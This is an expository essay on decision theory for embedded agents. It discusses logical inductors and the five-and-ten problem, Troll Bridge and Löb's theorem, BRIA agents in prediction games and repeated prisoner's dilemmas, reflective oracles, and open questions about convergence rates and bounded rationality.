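Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. Every day, it uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate its reward if it takes the $5 and its reward if it takes the $10. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. The agent therefore takes the $5. This cancels every bet conditional on taking the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. The agent can keep taking the $5 forever without violating the criterion.

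The problem arises because a falsehood implies every statement. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, it also proves both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a billion dollars". For a coherent reasoner, probabilities conditional on a statement that PA refutes are undefined.

People often reason sensibly about such suppositions. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine asking a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A good answer was that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved in 1994, any sentence could be derived from its falsity, but the 1993 answer still seems better than "1 = 2". A logical inductor probably gives reasonable answers until the deductive process refutes the supposition, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this.

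One remedy is for the agent to occasionally try each action at random. The trader then loses money whenever the agent happens to take the $10, and the agent learns to take it nearly every time. But an agent that tries everything will eventually do something irreversible. The essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world. BRIAs face the same danger because they must keep testing hypotheses that predict too much reward.

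Random trials can also mislead the agent about deliberate choices. Suppose that, besides the money it takes, the agent receives $100 multiplied by the inductor's probability that it will take the $5. By taking the $5 almost every time, it could get nearly $105 a day. But the inductor can't predict when a random trial will occur, so its probability is the same on trial days as on other days. In the trials, taking the $10 therefore always pays $5 more, so the agent learns to take the $10 and ends up with little more than $10 a day.

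Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches an agent that learns from what other agents in the same series did and from what various traders predicted. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a program that calculates the result of each possible action, so their theory avoids the problem by assuming an answer to the question of what would have happened.

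Oesterheld and colleagues never assign a reward to an option that the agent did not take. They illustrate this with an offer that resembles V. One option pays a certain 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents in this situation and nothing otherwise. No deterministic agent can both know what each option pays and choose the better one. If it took the 50 cents, the other option would be worth $1, and if it took the other option, that option would be worth nothing.

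A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents because a hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 50 cents is always right, while the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. The dollar that the other option "would have paid" does not affect what the BRIA learns.

The essay on counterfactuals still allows questions about what would have happened, but it restricts the answers. It argues that the reward an agent expects if she learns that she will act should equal the reward she expects acting to cause, because a bookmaker can exploit any difference. For example, suppose that she values a $1 bet at 60 cents if she learns that she will act, but at 80 cents as a consequence of acting. The bookmaker first buys the bet from her for 61 cents, with the deal void unless she acts. He then arranges that acting also commits her to buying the same bet for 79 cents. If she acts, she loses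 18 cents whatever the outcome of the bet, and if she doesn't, she gains nothing.

Yet an agent that treats its actions purely as suppositions fails in the Troll Bridge thought experiment. The agent gets nothing for staying put and $10 for crossing a bridge, unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge as it crosses and the agent loses $10. Anyone who trusts PA should cross, but an agent that follows PA's proofs does not. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it loses $10".

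1. Suppose that PA proves B. The agent then stays put, unless PA also proves something that conflicts with B.
2. So if the agent crosses anyway, PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. This makes B true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves B, then B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, and the agent never crosses.

The essay proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in real situations but may differ within a hypothetical argument. The agent could then expect $10 from crossing even when supposing that PA proves B. This blocks the first step, so the proof of B fails and both expectations can remain at $10. The proposal is promising, but it still lacks rules to make the two expectations agree whenever they should.

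### Choices that another agent predicts

When agents predict each other, the proposals differ on rational choice as well as logic. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves, Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect, while Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate. Cooperation follows from *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken.

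Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace Nash equilibrium with *embedded equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best one given how similar the players really are. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each strategy only has to be the best one given what that player believes about the similarity. They prove convergence for the subjective version, which is a weaker guarantee.

BRIAs generally make the choices that evidential decision theory recommends. Suppose an agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 25 + 50p cents, and option 2 pays 25p cents more than option 1. An agent certain to take option 1 gets 75 cents and one certain to take option 2 gets 25, so evidential decision theory recommends option 1. A causal decision theorist would recommend option 2, because for any fixed p it pays at least as much as option 1.

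In many learning theories, an agent should minimise *regret*, the gap between its reward and what the best option would have paid. The agent that always takes option 1 has a regret of 25 cents, while the agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns 50 cents less. Oesterheld and colleagues reasonably reject this standard because it favours the agent that earns less.

They also study two BRIAs that play the same game round after round. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. (The theory scales these amounts to lie between 0 and 1.) Each player can guarantee herself $1 by defecting. According to their *folk theorem*, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of BRIAs settles on a pattern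 as close to it as we like. The two might nearly always cooperate, or they might take turns defecting and average $2.50 each. Conversely, every BRIA earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

The agents cooperate because of how they test the alternatives, not because they fear retaliation, since each considers only the current round. Suppose both estimate that they will earn $2 a round, and a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises $4. Each agent reserves a small share of rounds for testing such hypotheses, and the other agent defects in those rounds. The hypothesis earns $1 per test, $3 less than it promised, so the agent may reject it.

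Neither player ever tests defection while the other cooperates. The criterion permits this, but the players would have to coordinate their tests, and the theorem doesn't explain how they would come to coordinate. Other pairs of BRIAs defect almost all the time. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but gives no reason to expect it.

### Results that would settle the disagreements

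Pettigrew's supporters can argue that logical induction gives no advice to someone who has to bet today. A proof that its prices become reliable within a reasonable time would answer this objection. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory has no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation a task needs.

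No computable convergence rate can cover all theorems, but one might exist for a restricted class, such as sentences about programs with known running times. A rate for a single pattern would prove little, because the designer of an inductor could give a trader that exploits that pattern a large budget from the start. The rate should cover a whole class of patterns, such as all those that a linear-time trader with a short program can detect. The probabilities should also become accurate in much less time than it takes to compute the answers, because nobody needs them once the answers are known. If someone proved that no inductor can achieve this, the case for logical induction as practical guidance would be much weaker.

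Experiments could also help. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. Levine poses a related problem about two copies of a program that each cooperate once they find a proof that the other will. The problem is to determine how high the limit on proof length must be for them to cooperate. If that limit grows only polynomially with the length of the program, proof may be practical in cases that otherwise call for probabilities.

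The central dispute about reflective oracles is whether players have any reason to share one. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a solution, known to all the players, to their circular beliefs. A learning process by which players with different oracles come to agree just by playing would help, as would a proof that players still reach equilibrium when their oracles disagree about programs that never halt.

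Meulemans and colleagues partly explain why agents might agree. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, like AI systems built from the same base model, or because they found similar solutions to the same task. Two copies of one program might well share an oracle, but this doesn't explain how unrelated programs would. Without such an explanation, reflective oracles show that perfect mutual prediction is consistent, but not how real players could achieve it. The coordinated tests in the folk theorem need the same kind of explanation.

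Theories of limited belief allow many belief sets but give no rule for choosing among them. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) proposes balancing idealisation against the agent's logical abilities, but leaves open what makes a balance right. De Finetti's theorem provides a standard for unlimited reasoners, who must follow exactly the rules of coherence to avoid a sure loss. A similar theorem for limited reasoners would identify the closure rules they need to avoid losing to opponents with equally limited computing power. We might then be able to say whether someone who proved A on Monday and "if A then B" on Tuesday is at fault if she still doubts B on Wednesday.

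Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed another standard, *bounded optimality*, under which a program is rational if it is the best in some set of programs with limited resources. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that such programs are generally hard to design, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes. They deny that any theory could specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. This doesn't rule out a norm for particular kinds of problem. They also ask whether a stricter version of their own criterion would imply coherence properties like those of a logical inductor. If it did, rules for belief would follow from the requirements for choosing well.
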